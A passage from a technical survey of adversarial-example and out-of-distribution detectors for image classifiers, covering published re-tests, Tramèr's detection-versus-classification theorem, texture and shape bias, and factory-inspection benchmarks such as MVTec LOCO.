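Another detector looked for unusual activity in directions along which clean images hardly vary. It worked on handwritten digits because these directions mostly correspond to pixels near the border, which are almost always black in that dataset, and the attacks had slightly brightened them. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and altered images.

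Statistical tests on batches of images also failed. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test did not detect 100 altered digits or 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images, even though the alterations were not designed to evade it. MMD's theoretical guarantee applies to the exact test, but researchers use an approximation because the exact test takes too much computation. A detector based on the density of a network's features failed on CIFAR-10 because it rated the altered image as more normal than the original in 80% of cases.

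To simulate the third attacker, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the detector with the extra class, using different training images, and attacked the copy. The altered images also got past the real detector 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Keeping a detector's parameters secret therefore provides little protection if an attacker can train a similar detector.

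An obvious response is to combine several detectors. He, Wei and colleagues tested this in the same year in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, starting with feature squeezing. On CIFAR-10, reducing the number of brightness levels raised the average change an attacker needed to make from 0.21 to 0.95, equivalent to changing each pixel value by about four levels out of 255 instead of one. Median smoothing did not raise it. The combined detector also failed against an attacker who knew about it.

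He et al. combined three independently developed detectors. Evading all three required barely more change to an image than evading the strongest one. They suggest that this is because an altered image that evades one detector often evades others too. If three detectors each missed 10% of attacks and their misses were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would evade all three. But an adaptive attacker looks for images that all of them miss.

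### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020, developers were running adaptive tests on nearly all newly published defences, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen of these defences from three leading machine learning conferences and found every one weaker than its developers had claimed. Most were designed to label altered images correctly, but five, including one for speech recognition, had a detection step.

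One of the five was the pair of tests by Yu and colleagues, which had caught about half of the altered ImageNet images in their own adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues cut the defended classifier's accuracy to below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the tests detected none of the altered images. The defence was based on the assumption that no image could be both stable under noise and close to a class boundary, but Tramèr and colleagues found images that were both.

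Researchers have defeated two detectors by matching features. The attacker picks a clean photograph of another class, such as a bicycle, and alters an image of a truck until the network computes nearly the same internal numbers for both. Any detector that uses only those numbers must then give the two images nearly the same score. Unfamiliar images sometimes match familiar ones in this way by accident. One of the two detectors compares an image's logits with those of a noisy copy. The attack reduced its classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and a version that also accounted for the random noise reduced it to 0%.

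Many of the developers' own tests used attacks that were too complicated or had the wrong goal. One system had a separate detector for each class and consulted only the one for the predicted class. Its developers tested an attack that tried to fool all the detectors at once, which is needlessly hard. Tramèr and colleagues targeted only the detector the system would consult and lowered the accuracy from 30% to 11%.

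A different warning sign in the speech detector's test was that some attacks had failed even with no limit on how much they could change the recording. An attacker without a limit could replace the recording entirely, so such failures point to a fault in the test. After fixing several details, Tramèr and colleagues succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended system.

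No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues therefore warn against using their attacks as a standard test, since someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop a given attack.

### Four more in 2021

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) identified a more general reason why adaptive tests had been too easy for detectors to pass. Most tests added the attacker's two conditions, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, into one number to minimize. The search could then use up much of the permitted change making an image look even more normal to the detector while the classifier still labelled it correctly. The paper's attacks avoid this by working on whichever condition the image does not yet meet.

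They tested four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The first plants weaknesses in the classifier, so that attacks exploit them and leave a recognizable pattern. The second is a network that takes the classifier's activations as input. The third compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier run on a transformed version of the image. The fourth uses statistics on the differences between neighbouring pixels, much like the co-occurrence counts on noise residuals.

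The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. An attack succeeded if the image got the wrong label the attacker chose and the detector did not flag it. At the threshold used, the detector flags 5% of clean images. The limits are the most each pixel value could change, as a share of the full brightness range.

| Detector | Reported originally | Re-test, limit 1% | Re-test, limit 3.1% |
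|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Network reading activations | 13 or less | 83 | 100 |
| Two classifiers compared | 9 or less | 93 | 100 |
| Pixel differences | 3 | 99 | 100 |

The four systems stopped at least 87% of attacks, according to their developers. In the re-test, they stopped at most 17% with the smaller limit and none with the larger one. Even with thresholds that falsely flagged half of all clean images, 62% to 98% of attacks succeeded at the larger limit.

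For the first three detectors, Bryniarski and colleagues used the developers' trained models, and the developers of the first two confirmed that the altered images evaded their detectors. The fourth re-test is less exact because Bryniarski's team rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of its original final stage and tested only the simpler of its two sets of statistics.

### Is detection easier than classification?

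Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than labelling altered images correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, the best possible detector can withstand alterations at most twice as large as the best possible classifier can.

In his proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on a photograph at distance ε if it labels the clean photograph correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε. A robust classifier can't reject, so it must label every version correctly. He proves that from any detector that is robust at distance ε on some share of photographs, one can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2 on at least the same share and at least as accurate on clean photographs.

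The new classifier runs the detector and, if the detector accepts the image, returns its label. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

To see why this works, let x be a clean photograph of a truck on which the detector is robust, and let x̂ be an altered version at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, robustness already guarantees the label "truck". If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

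d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector labels every image that it accepts within ε of x as "truck", so x′ also gives the right label.

For example, suppose images were points on a line, with the truck photograph at 0 and ε = 8. The detector accepts points up to 3 as trucks, rejects those from 3 to 8, and accepts points beyond 8 as buses. If an altered image is at 4, the detector rejects it and the search covers 0 to 8, where the only accepted points are trucks. If the altered image is at 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and could find a bus, so the guarantee holds only up to 4, half of ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

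Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that lies within ε/2 of another image the classifier labels differently. The proof uses an image halfway between the clean photograph and the altered one, which exists for the usual measures of pixel change but not for every measure. For instance, if distance is the number of changed pixels, no image lies halfway between two images that differ in one pixel. Tramèr's claim that this direction holds for an arbitrary metric is therefore slightly too broad.

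The reverse construction can also reduce performance on clean photographs, because it rejects those that lie too close to a boundary. Tramèr cites a classifier that provably withstands changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 on 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The detector built from it would withstand changes of up to 8 levels on that 39%, but it might reject or mislabel all the other photographs, even unaltered ones.

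### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that any robust detector can be turned into an equally robust classifier at half the distance. This requires a search through all nearby images, which is far too slow for real networks, so a fast, robust detector could exist even if no fast, robust classifier did.

Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier of this kind would be a surprising breakthrough. His construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing time does. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on altered images can already resist attacks on all their own training photographs but do much worse on new ones. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't prove that extra computation when the classifier runs could not help.

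Some known limits on classifiers also carry over to detectors. For certain artificial tasks, earlier researchers had proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must be vulnerable to alterations of some size ε. By the theorem, any detector with the same clean accuracy must be vulnerable at 2ε. (Tramèr's text says ε/2 here, but his theorem supports only the weaker claim.)

The main practical use of the theorem is to check published claims. From a detector's reported error rates, Tramèr calculates the robust accuracy that it implicitly claims:

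robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarms + misses + ordinary classification errors)

For example, the developers of one CIFAR-10 detector reported 20% false alarms and 19% misses under an adaptive attack. Combined with their classifier's 5% error rate, these figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at half the distance. On handwritten digits, the same developers allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often have replaced a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could be expected to notice, so their attack must have been too weak.

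Twelve of the fourteen detectors Tramèr checked implied a classifier more robust than the best available at the time. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for several of the detectors already described.

| Detector | Images | Implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Digits | 99 | 72 |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 81 | 59 |
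| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 67 | 54 |
| Two tests by Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 7 | 5 |
| Logits compared with a noisy copy | CIFAR-10 | 66 | 79 |

Many of the developers had reported results only for fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats these results as claims about the worst possible attack. The table therefore shows how misleading such results are as a measure of security. It doesn't show that the developers made up or miscalculated anything.

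A suspiciously good result is a reason to doubt a detector, but the last row shows that a detector can pass the check and still be weak. Its implied robust accuracy of 66% was plausible, since good classifiers achieved 79% at half the distance, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced it to 0% with an adaptive attack.

Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector Tramèr cites had a robust accuracy of 37% against pixel changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, close to the certified classifier's 39% at 4 levels. At 16 levels, the detector had 32%, compared with the classifier's 33% at 8 levels.

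The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of their size does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Adding one small patch and then another in the opposite corner gives an image with two patches, which no single small patch could produce. The theorem also does not cover unfamiliar images such as the horse, for which no label is correct, or attackers who don't know about the detector.

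### Detectors from 2026

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies four familiar measures to vision-language models such as CLIP: nearest-neighbour distance, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), Mahalanobis distance and density. The results look almost perfect against attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector. With CLIP's convolutional version, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.7% on ImageNet.

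Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested attacks designed to keep the detector score low. The attacker knew the model and the type of score, but not which clean images the detector would use for comparison. The table gives AUROC in percent for matching images with captions on two collections of captioned photographs.

| Model and score | Photographs | Attack ignores the detector | Attack targets the detector |
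|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional, nearest neighbour | Flickr30k | 99.99 | 67.82 |
| CLIP, transformer, nearest neighbour | Flickr30k | 100 | 61.16 |
| CLIP, transformer, LID | Flickr30k | 99.37 | 31.56 |
| CLIP, transformer, LID | COCO | 99.98 | 83.82 |
| CLIP, convolutional, LID | COCO | 99.54 | 93.14 |

An AUROC of 31.56% means that the detector usually rated altered images as more normal than clean ones. The scores held up better on COCO, especially with LID, but the results hardly support the claim that GeoDetect reliably detects adaptive attacks.

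Some of the better results may also be due to a weak attack. With another model, ALBEF, LID had an AUROC of 74% on Flickr30k against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it and 90% against a version that was. A real attacker would choose the first version, so LID should be credited with at most 74%.

GeoDetect also includes a theorem that altered images should lie farther from clean ones on average. But the argument assumes that an attack pushes an image's features as far as possible from the clean distribution. An attacker who knows the detector has good reason to keep those features close to it, so the theorem provides little assurance against adaptive attacks.

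*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector when an operator replaces the classifier. A detector trained on the old network's activations won't work on the new one's. GraphRectify keeps the detector's trained core and learns a small correction that makes the new network's activations resemble the old one's.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used detector-aware attacks throughout their final evaluation, whereas most earlier developers added them as a separate test. They ran each method 540 times, combining three image collections, three changes of network, five amounts of training data, four attacks and three repetitions. Overall, GraphRectify had a higher AUROC than a detector trained from scratch on the new network, although training from scratch was still competitive when data were very scarce.

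That comparison shows whether reusing a detector is better than replacing it, but not whether either option is secure. An average over four attacks can hide one that nearly always works, and an attacker would use that one. The same researchers' response profiles also did much worse against attacks that targeted the detector.

Outside teams have re-tested the detectors from 2017, 2020 and 2021 described above, and nearly all of them did much worse than their developers had reported. No outside team appears to have published a re-test of GeoDetect, GraphRectify or response profiles, so their results against adaptive attacks are probably best treated as upper limits on security.

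### Attacks on detectors of unfamiliar images

An attacker can also target a detector of unfamiliar images, for example by making an unfamiliar image look familiar so that the system accepts a horse as a truck. This is easier than evading a detector of altered images, because any label for the horse is wrong and the attacker needs only a low detector score.

An attacker can defeat the energy score by raising a single logit. The energy of an image is never higher than minus its largest logit, so raising any one logit to 10 forces the energy to −10 or lower, whatever the picture shows. Raising one logit far above the others also makes the softmax score low, so an ordinary attack that produces a confident wrong label defeats both scores even if it wasn't designed to. An attacker can also defeat distance scores, but must instead move the image's features close to those of training images.

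An attacker may instead try to make a familiar image look unfamiliar. The classifier may still label the truck correctly, but the detector raises an alarm. An attacker could use this to stop a vehicle or a production line, or to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the detector off. Tests that count only wrong labels would miss this attack.

One defence is to extend outlier exposure to altered outliers. The developer trains the network on whichever version of each outlier within ε makes the network most confident.

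In practice, training uses an attack to find these worst versions, so the network may still fail against a stronger attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein broke two published defences this way in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free*.

A *certified* detector avoids the problem by calculating a limit on the network's confidence that holds for every altered version of an image. One method calculates the range of values each number in the network can take. If one feature can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives a guaranteed range for the output.

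However, the ranges grow too wide. If a later layer subtracts a feature from itself, the true result is always 0, but the method treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can make the guarantee useless unless the developer trains the network to keep the ranges narrow. Such training restricts what the network can learn and usually lowers accuracy on clean photographs. Meinke and colleagues describe the earlier certified method as hard to train and say it significantly limits accuracy.

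Their alternative leaves the main classifier largely alone and adds a small certified network that estimates the probability p_in that an image is familiar. With K classes, the combined probability of class k is

p(class k) = p_in × p_main(class k) + (1 − p_in) / K

If the small network guarantees that p_in stays below 0.2 for every altered version of a horse, then with four classes no label can get a probability above 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4, however confident the main classifier is. The main classifier can be as accurate as any other. But the guarantee depends entirely on the small network, which learns from examples of outliers. If the small network mistakes an unfamiliar image for a familiar one before anyone alters it, the guarantee for that image will be weak. This is most likely with near-OOD images.

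### What a credible evaluation contains

A credible evaluation first tests the detector against a strong attack that was not designed to evade it, because a detector that fails this test needs no further study. It then tests the whole system against attacks that target the detector's weakest assumption. Carlini and Wagner advise against relying on simple attacks such as FGSM, because many weak detectors catch them.

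Developers should count the detector as having failed on an image if *any* attack succeeds on it. If one attack evades the detector on half of the images and a second evades it on the other half, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. This rule also ensures that the detector doesn't look better just because an adaptive attack worked less well than a standard one.

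Developers should check the attack before they trust the detector if the attack's success rate does not rise as the permitted change to the image grows, or does not reach 100% when there is no limit. They should also check it if robust accuracy is far higher than the best classifiers achieve with half the permitted change. If an attack fails, the developers should find out why, as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout.

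An evaluation of a detector should report the false-alarm and detection rates at a fixed threshold as well as AUROC, because Tramèr could not calculate robust accuracy from AUROC alone. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. The evaluation should also give the accuracy on clean images with the detector in place, since a system can avoid all wrong labels by rejecting every image. A detector of unfamiliar images should be tested on unfamiliar images altered to pass as familiar and on familiar images altered to cause false alarms. The tests should cover more than images of digits, because several detectors that worked on digits failed on CIFAR-10.

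Finally, developers should release their code and trained models for others to attack. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the code was not available. Outside testing matters because a detector that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Without a proof, the best evidence for a detector is that skilled people with full access have tried and failed to break it and have reported their methods.

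## What summary statistics miss about the arrangement of a scene

A detector that adds up features over the whole image will miss images that have the same features as a familiar image but in different places. An attacker usually has to search for images that a detector misses, but can work out this large group directly from the detector's formula.

Let f(s) be the feature vector at position s, and suppose the detector describes an image by the sum

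T = g(f(1)) + g(f(2)) + … + g(f(P))

A Gram matrix multiplies the feature vector at each position by its own transpose and sums the results. A histogram counts how many values fall into each bin. Moving the feature vectors to other positions only changes the order in which they are added or counted, so these statistics stay the same, and so does any score computed from them. The same holds for a channel's average and its maximum.

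Suppose a picture of a face has four cells and two channels, one for round dark shapes and one for horizontal lines. A cell containing an eye has the features (2, 1), and a cell containing half a mouth has (0, 3).

| Picture | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Rows swapped | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

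In both pictures, the two eyes contribute rows (8, 4) and (4, 2) to the Gram matrix, and the mouth contributes (0, 0) and (0, 18). These add up to a matrix with rows (8, 4) and (4, 20) whether the mouth is below the eyes or above them. The two pictures also have the same histograms, including the kind that Mondal and Sundaramoorthi use in HAct, which pools a layer's values without recording their positions.

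Two eyes and two half-mouths can fill four positions in six ways, all with the same summary statistics. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 positions. If its 49 feature vectors all differ, they can be arranged in about 6 × 10^62 ways. These arrangements also share the same statistics, so no threshold on those statistics can separate the right one from the rest.

One remedy is to compare each position with a neighbour. *Dynamic Texture Synthesis by Incorporating Long-range Spatial and Temporal Correlations*, a 2021 paper on generating moving textures, calls Gram matrices "totally blind" to global arrangement and replaces them with shifted ones, which multiply the features at each position by those a fixed step away. With a step of one cell down, the face gives a matrix with rows (0, 12) and (0, 6), and the swapped picture gives one with rows (0, 0) and (12, 6). The grey-level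 co-occurrence matrix applies the same idea to pixels. Each shifted matrix covers only one step, so a detector would need many to check parts that are far apart.

### Matching the statistics without the scene

Texture synthesis demonstrates the problem on real photographs. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) start with random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels until its Gram matrices nearly match those of a chosen image. They compute these matrices from several layers of VGG-19, an older convolutional network.

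Given a photograph of gravel or leaves, the method can produce an image almost indistinguishable from the original. With an ordinary ImageNet photograph, it keeps recognizable local detail but loses the layout of the scene. The intact regions grow as the method matches deeper layers, because features there respond to larger areas of the image.

A longer list of statistics doesn't necessarily prevent this. The full version matches about 852,000 numbers, more than the roughly 150,000 pixel values in a colour image 224 pixels wide. But Gatys and colleagues cut the list to about 177,000 numbers with hardly any loss of quality, so most of the numbers are redundant. The match is also approximate, so a very sensitive detector might still notice a difference.

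One of the source images used by Gatys and colleagues had a yellow box near the bottom left corner, and the box reappeared there in the generated textures. The Gram matrix contains no positions, so the information had to come from the features. The researchers found channels active only along the image's edges, possibly because the network pads each feature map with zeros before processing it.

### What deep features already record

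The main objection to this argument is that the proof rearranges feature vectors, while a real change to a scene rearranges objects, and the network then computes new features. A deep feature can depend on a large part of the image. If a third channel covered all four cells and output 5 when eyes were above a mouth and 0 otherwise, swapping the rows would change its output from 5 to 0. Its diagonal entry in the Gram matrix would fall from 25 to 0, and the detector could detect the change.

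How much information about arrangement is lost therefore depends on how much of it the network's features record, which has to be measured. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct ImageNet label was among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Either the Gram matrix keeps most of the information about arrangement, or the network can label ImageNet photographs with very little of it.

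Brendel and Bethge (2019) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They built BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 in which each feature depends on only a small square of the image. BagNet computes the evidence for every class in each square and averages it over the image, so it cannot use the positions of the squares. Its top five predictions included the right label for 87.6% of photographs when the squares were 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5% when they were 17 pixels wide.

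From individual squares, BagNet often identified a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs were holding up their catch. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, five separate wheels would be stronger evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

A score based on five guesses makes BagNet look closer to an ordinary network than it is. With only one guess, the 33-pixel version is right about 61% of the time, compared with about 76% for a standard ResNet-50. BagNet shows that a network can do well without using the arrangement of a scene, but not that ordinary networks ignore it, so Brendel and Bethge tested an ordinary network, VGG-16, on texturized photographs. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures much harder to recognize. But this test favours VGG-16, because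 the synthesis matches the features of a very similar network.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks rely more on shape or texture. They used style transfer to create 1,280 images in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, then asked people and networks to choose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50.

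The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. BagNet could not adapt this way. A version using squares 9 pixels wide had a top-five accuracy of 70% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but 10% when trained and tested on the repainted images. ResNet-50 reached 79% on the same repainted task.

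Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original interpretation. They argue that the "texture" in these images still contained colours and pieces of outline. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more evidence for the texture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to think about shape.

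Their own test removes one kind of information at a time. Smoothing the image suppresses texture. Cutting it into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces suppresses overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
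| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| CLIP, transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. This is a reasonable correction, but in their test, shuffling the pieces of an image creates false edges between them, which may account for some of the drop in performance, and smoothing leaves some texture behind.

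The disagreement matters less for a detector than it may seem, because both texture and local shape fit inside a small part of the image. Even the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy in the 3 × 3 test, which rearranged pieces about 75 pixels wide, so its labels evidently depend little on the overall layout.

However, people kept 97% of their accuracy in the same test, though they could presumably see that the picture was scrambled. A correct label doesn't show that the change went unnoticed. A network could likewise label a scrambled truck correctly while computing features that a detector would flag as unusual, and accuracy tests can't rule this out.

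The information a detector can safely ignore also depends on the subject of the images. In the same paper, networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas. Several medical networks relied heavily on colour. A texture statistic may therefore suit a land-use classifier better than a system that inspects assembled products.

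### The same pieces, two objects

Some experiments change the arrangement while keeping the local features. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) tested people and neural networks on animal silhouettes. In one version, they cut each silhouette along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This made people, but not the networks, worse at recognizing the animals. The method is limited because flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing and silhouettes hide many details.

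*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more demanding test. It used a diffusion model to generate sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A vision model passes only if it recognizes both objects. With nine possible categories, random guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

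| Model | ImageNet accuracy, one guess | Both objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP passed the anagram test more than three times as often. ResNet-50 passed only 16.7% of the time. Training on repainted images, which had greatly increased the preference for shape in the cue-conflict test, made little or no difference on the anagram test. A network can evidently prefer outlines to textures without becoming much better at using the arrangement of the parts.

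Doshi and colleagues then examined where the successful models combine the parts. In DINOv2, they stopped each patch from using information from more than one or two patches away. Doing this in the middle layers sharply reduced performance, while blocking only nearby information had little effect.

They also compared the features of different pictures. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces had more similar features than two wolves made from different pieces, even in the final layer. In a large model trained on images and text, the two wolves had more similar features by the final layer, and sharing pieces no longer mattered. This suggests that a distance-based detector built on ResNet-50 could mistake the elephant for a familiar wolf, while one built on the other model might not. The study did not test detectors, and the pictures were generated paintings, so the effect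 on ordinary photographs could be smaller.

Convolutional networks can also learn how parts are arranged when their task requires it. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, altered photographs of faces and gave them to two networks trained to identify people. Changing the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, changed the networks' output features more than replacing the eyes or mouth with another person's. Spacing helps to tell people apart, so training a network to identify them favors features that measure it.

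The Gram detector does not benefit much from such late features, because it works best with early layers, whose features see only small areas.

### Unrecognizable images that keep their label

A different test of what detectors notice comes from Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. An ordinary attack makes a small change that alters the label. Borji's attack makes a large change that *keeps* the correct label, until a person can no longer recognize the picture. It looks for an altered image x′ such that

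distance(x, x′) > ε and predicted class of x′ = true class of x

Each step changes the pixels to strengthen the network's evidence for the true class. If the image is then closer than ε to the original, the attack moves it back out to that distance. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 16 means that each pixel value typically changes by about 74 brightness levels out of 255.

Borji compared images before and after the attack, measuring texture by their grey-level co-occurrence statistics and shape by how well their edges overlapped. Both measures are 1 when nothing has changed. The table gives results for a ResNet-18, which labelled every altered image correctly.

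| Distance ε | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture similarity | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Edge overlap | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Recognized by people | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| Flagged by softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by energy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The thresholds were set to flag 5% of clean images. The softmax and energy scores failed completely because the attack makes the network more confident. For comparison, softmax flagged 53% of real house numbers and Mahalanobis distance flagged 70%. The results were similar for ResNet-152, a larger network, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

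Borji concludes that the attack destroys texture far faster than shape. The results support this only weakly, because the measures of texture and shape have different scales. If edges covered 30% of the pixels in each of two unrelated images, their edge overlap would be about 0.3 by chance. A separate classifier trained only on edge maps was right 10.5% of the time at the largest distance, no better than guessing among ten classes. The edges that survive seem to contain little usable information about shape.

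The Mahalanobis detector is also less reliable than its 100% detection rates imply. At a distance of 1, it flagged every image even though people could still recognize them as well as the originals, so it was responding to something other than the loss of a recognizable object. On a small vision transformer, it detected only 43% to 50% of the altered images. A nearest-neighbour detector that compares only the directions of feature vectors detected none, even on the ResNet. When the attack was also designed to keep the Mahalanobis distance low, detection fell from 100% to 0% and the attack still succeeded almost every time.

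Borji also compared whole Gram matrices before and after the attack using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match. The similarity stayed close to 1 throughout, and he calls the measure uninformative because strong overall colour dominates it. A Gram detector might still flag the images. Suppose one entry is 100 in both images and another falls from 4 to 0. The cosine similarity is still 0.999, but if the second entry normally ranges from 3 to 6, Sastry and Oore's method, which Borji did not test, gives it a deviation of 1.

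The figures for people are rough because they come from a pilot with five participants and between 12 and 23 judgements per altered column. But the fall from 88% to 8% is too large to be due to chance in a small sample.

### Missing and misplaced parts

Factory inspection is a more practical test of arrangement, because a product can have only normal parts and still be wrong. MVTec LOCO, a 2022 benchmark, separates two kinds of defect. A *structural* defect is local damage or contamination, such as a scratch, a dent or a stain. A *logical* defect breaks a rule about which parts should be present or where they should be. The detector trains only on pictures of correct products.

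The benchmark has five scenes: a breakfast box, a juice bottle, a box of pushpins, a bag of screws and a pair of electrical connectors. A common inspection method stores features from small patches of correct products and flags any new patch that is unlike all of them. This works well for scratches, which create patches that don't appear in correct products. But if a washer is missing from the bag of screws, the plastic underneath looks like plastic elsewhere in the bag, so every patch has a close match and the method flags nothing.

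Counting the parts catches this defect. Other defects need more information, as these examples based on the benchmark's rules show.

| Rule | Defect | What the detector must compare |
|---|---|---|
| The bag holds two washers | One washer is missing | The count of one part |
| The fruit on the label matches the juice | A cherry label is on orange juice | Several counts together |
| The fruit label is above the "100% juice" label | The labels are swapped | Positions of the parts |
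| Each compartment holds one pushpin | One holds two and another is empty | Counts in each compartment |
| The cable joins matching clamps | One end is in the wrong clamp | Connections between parts |

As with the kick scooter, only the combination is unusual in the mislabelled juice bottle. Suppose a detector counts cherry labels, orange labels, red juice and orange juice. Correct bottles have the counts (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 1), and the defective one has (1, 0, 0, 1). Comparing the whole list with those of correct bottles reveals the defect, because it differs from each of them in two places.

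### Counting parts and comparing sets

PSAD, short for part segmentation-based anomaly detection, counts parts by first assigning every pixel to one. Its developers label the parts in a few images and use many unlabelled ones to help train the segmentation network. For each new image, PSAD makes three comparisons with correct products:

- the share of pixels that belongs to each part
- the average features of each part
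- the features of small patches

Of PSAD's three scores, the first detects missing or extra parts, the second detects parts of the wrong kind, and the third detects local damage. Because the scores have different scales, PSAD adjusts each one using its usual values on correct products before adding them.

The "counts" are therefore areas, which means the detector doesn't have to separate touching objects. But an area can shrink even when no object is missing. If two washers normally cover 600 pixels each, removing one reduces the total from 1,200 to 600, and so does a screw lying across half of each washer. The segmentation can also mislabel objects it has never seen. If a coin replaces a washer of the same size and is labeled as a washer, the areas look normal, and PSAD then depends on its other two comparisons.

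SINBAD (set inspection-based anomaly detection) needs no part labels. It treats the features of an image as an unordered set and describes the set with histograms. It combines the feature channels in many random proportions and makes a histogram of each combination, rather than of each channel. It then measures how far these histograms are from those of correct products.

Combining the channels can distinguish the bicycle from the fence beside dinner plates, even though the two images have identical spoke histograms and identical rim histograms. Adding the spoke and rim values at each position gives 3, 0, 3 and 0 for the bicycle but 2, 1, 1 and 2 for the fence and plates, so the histograms of the sums differ.

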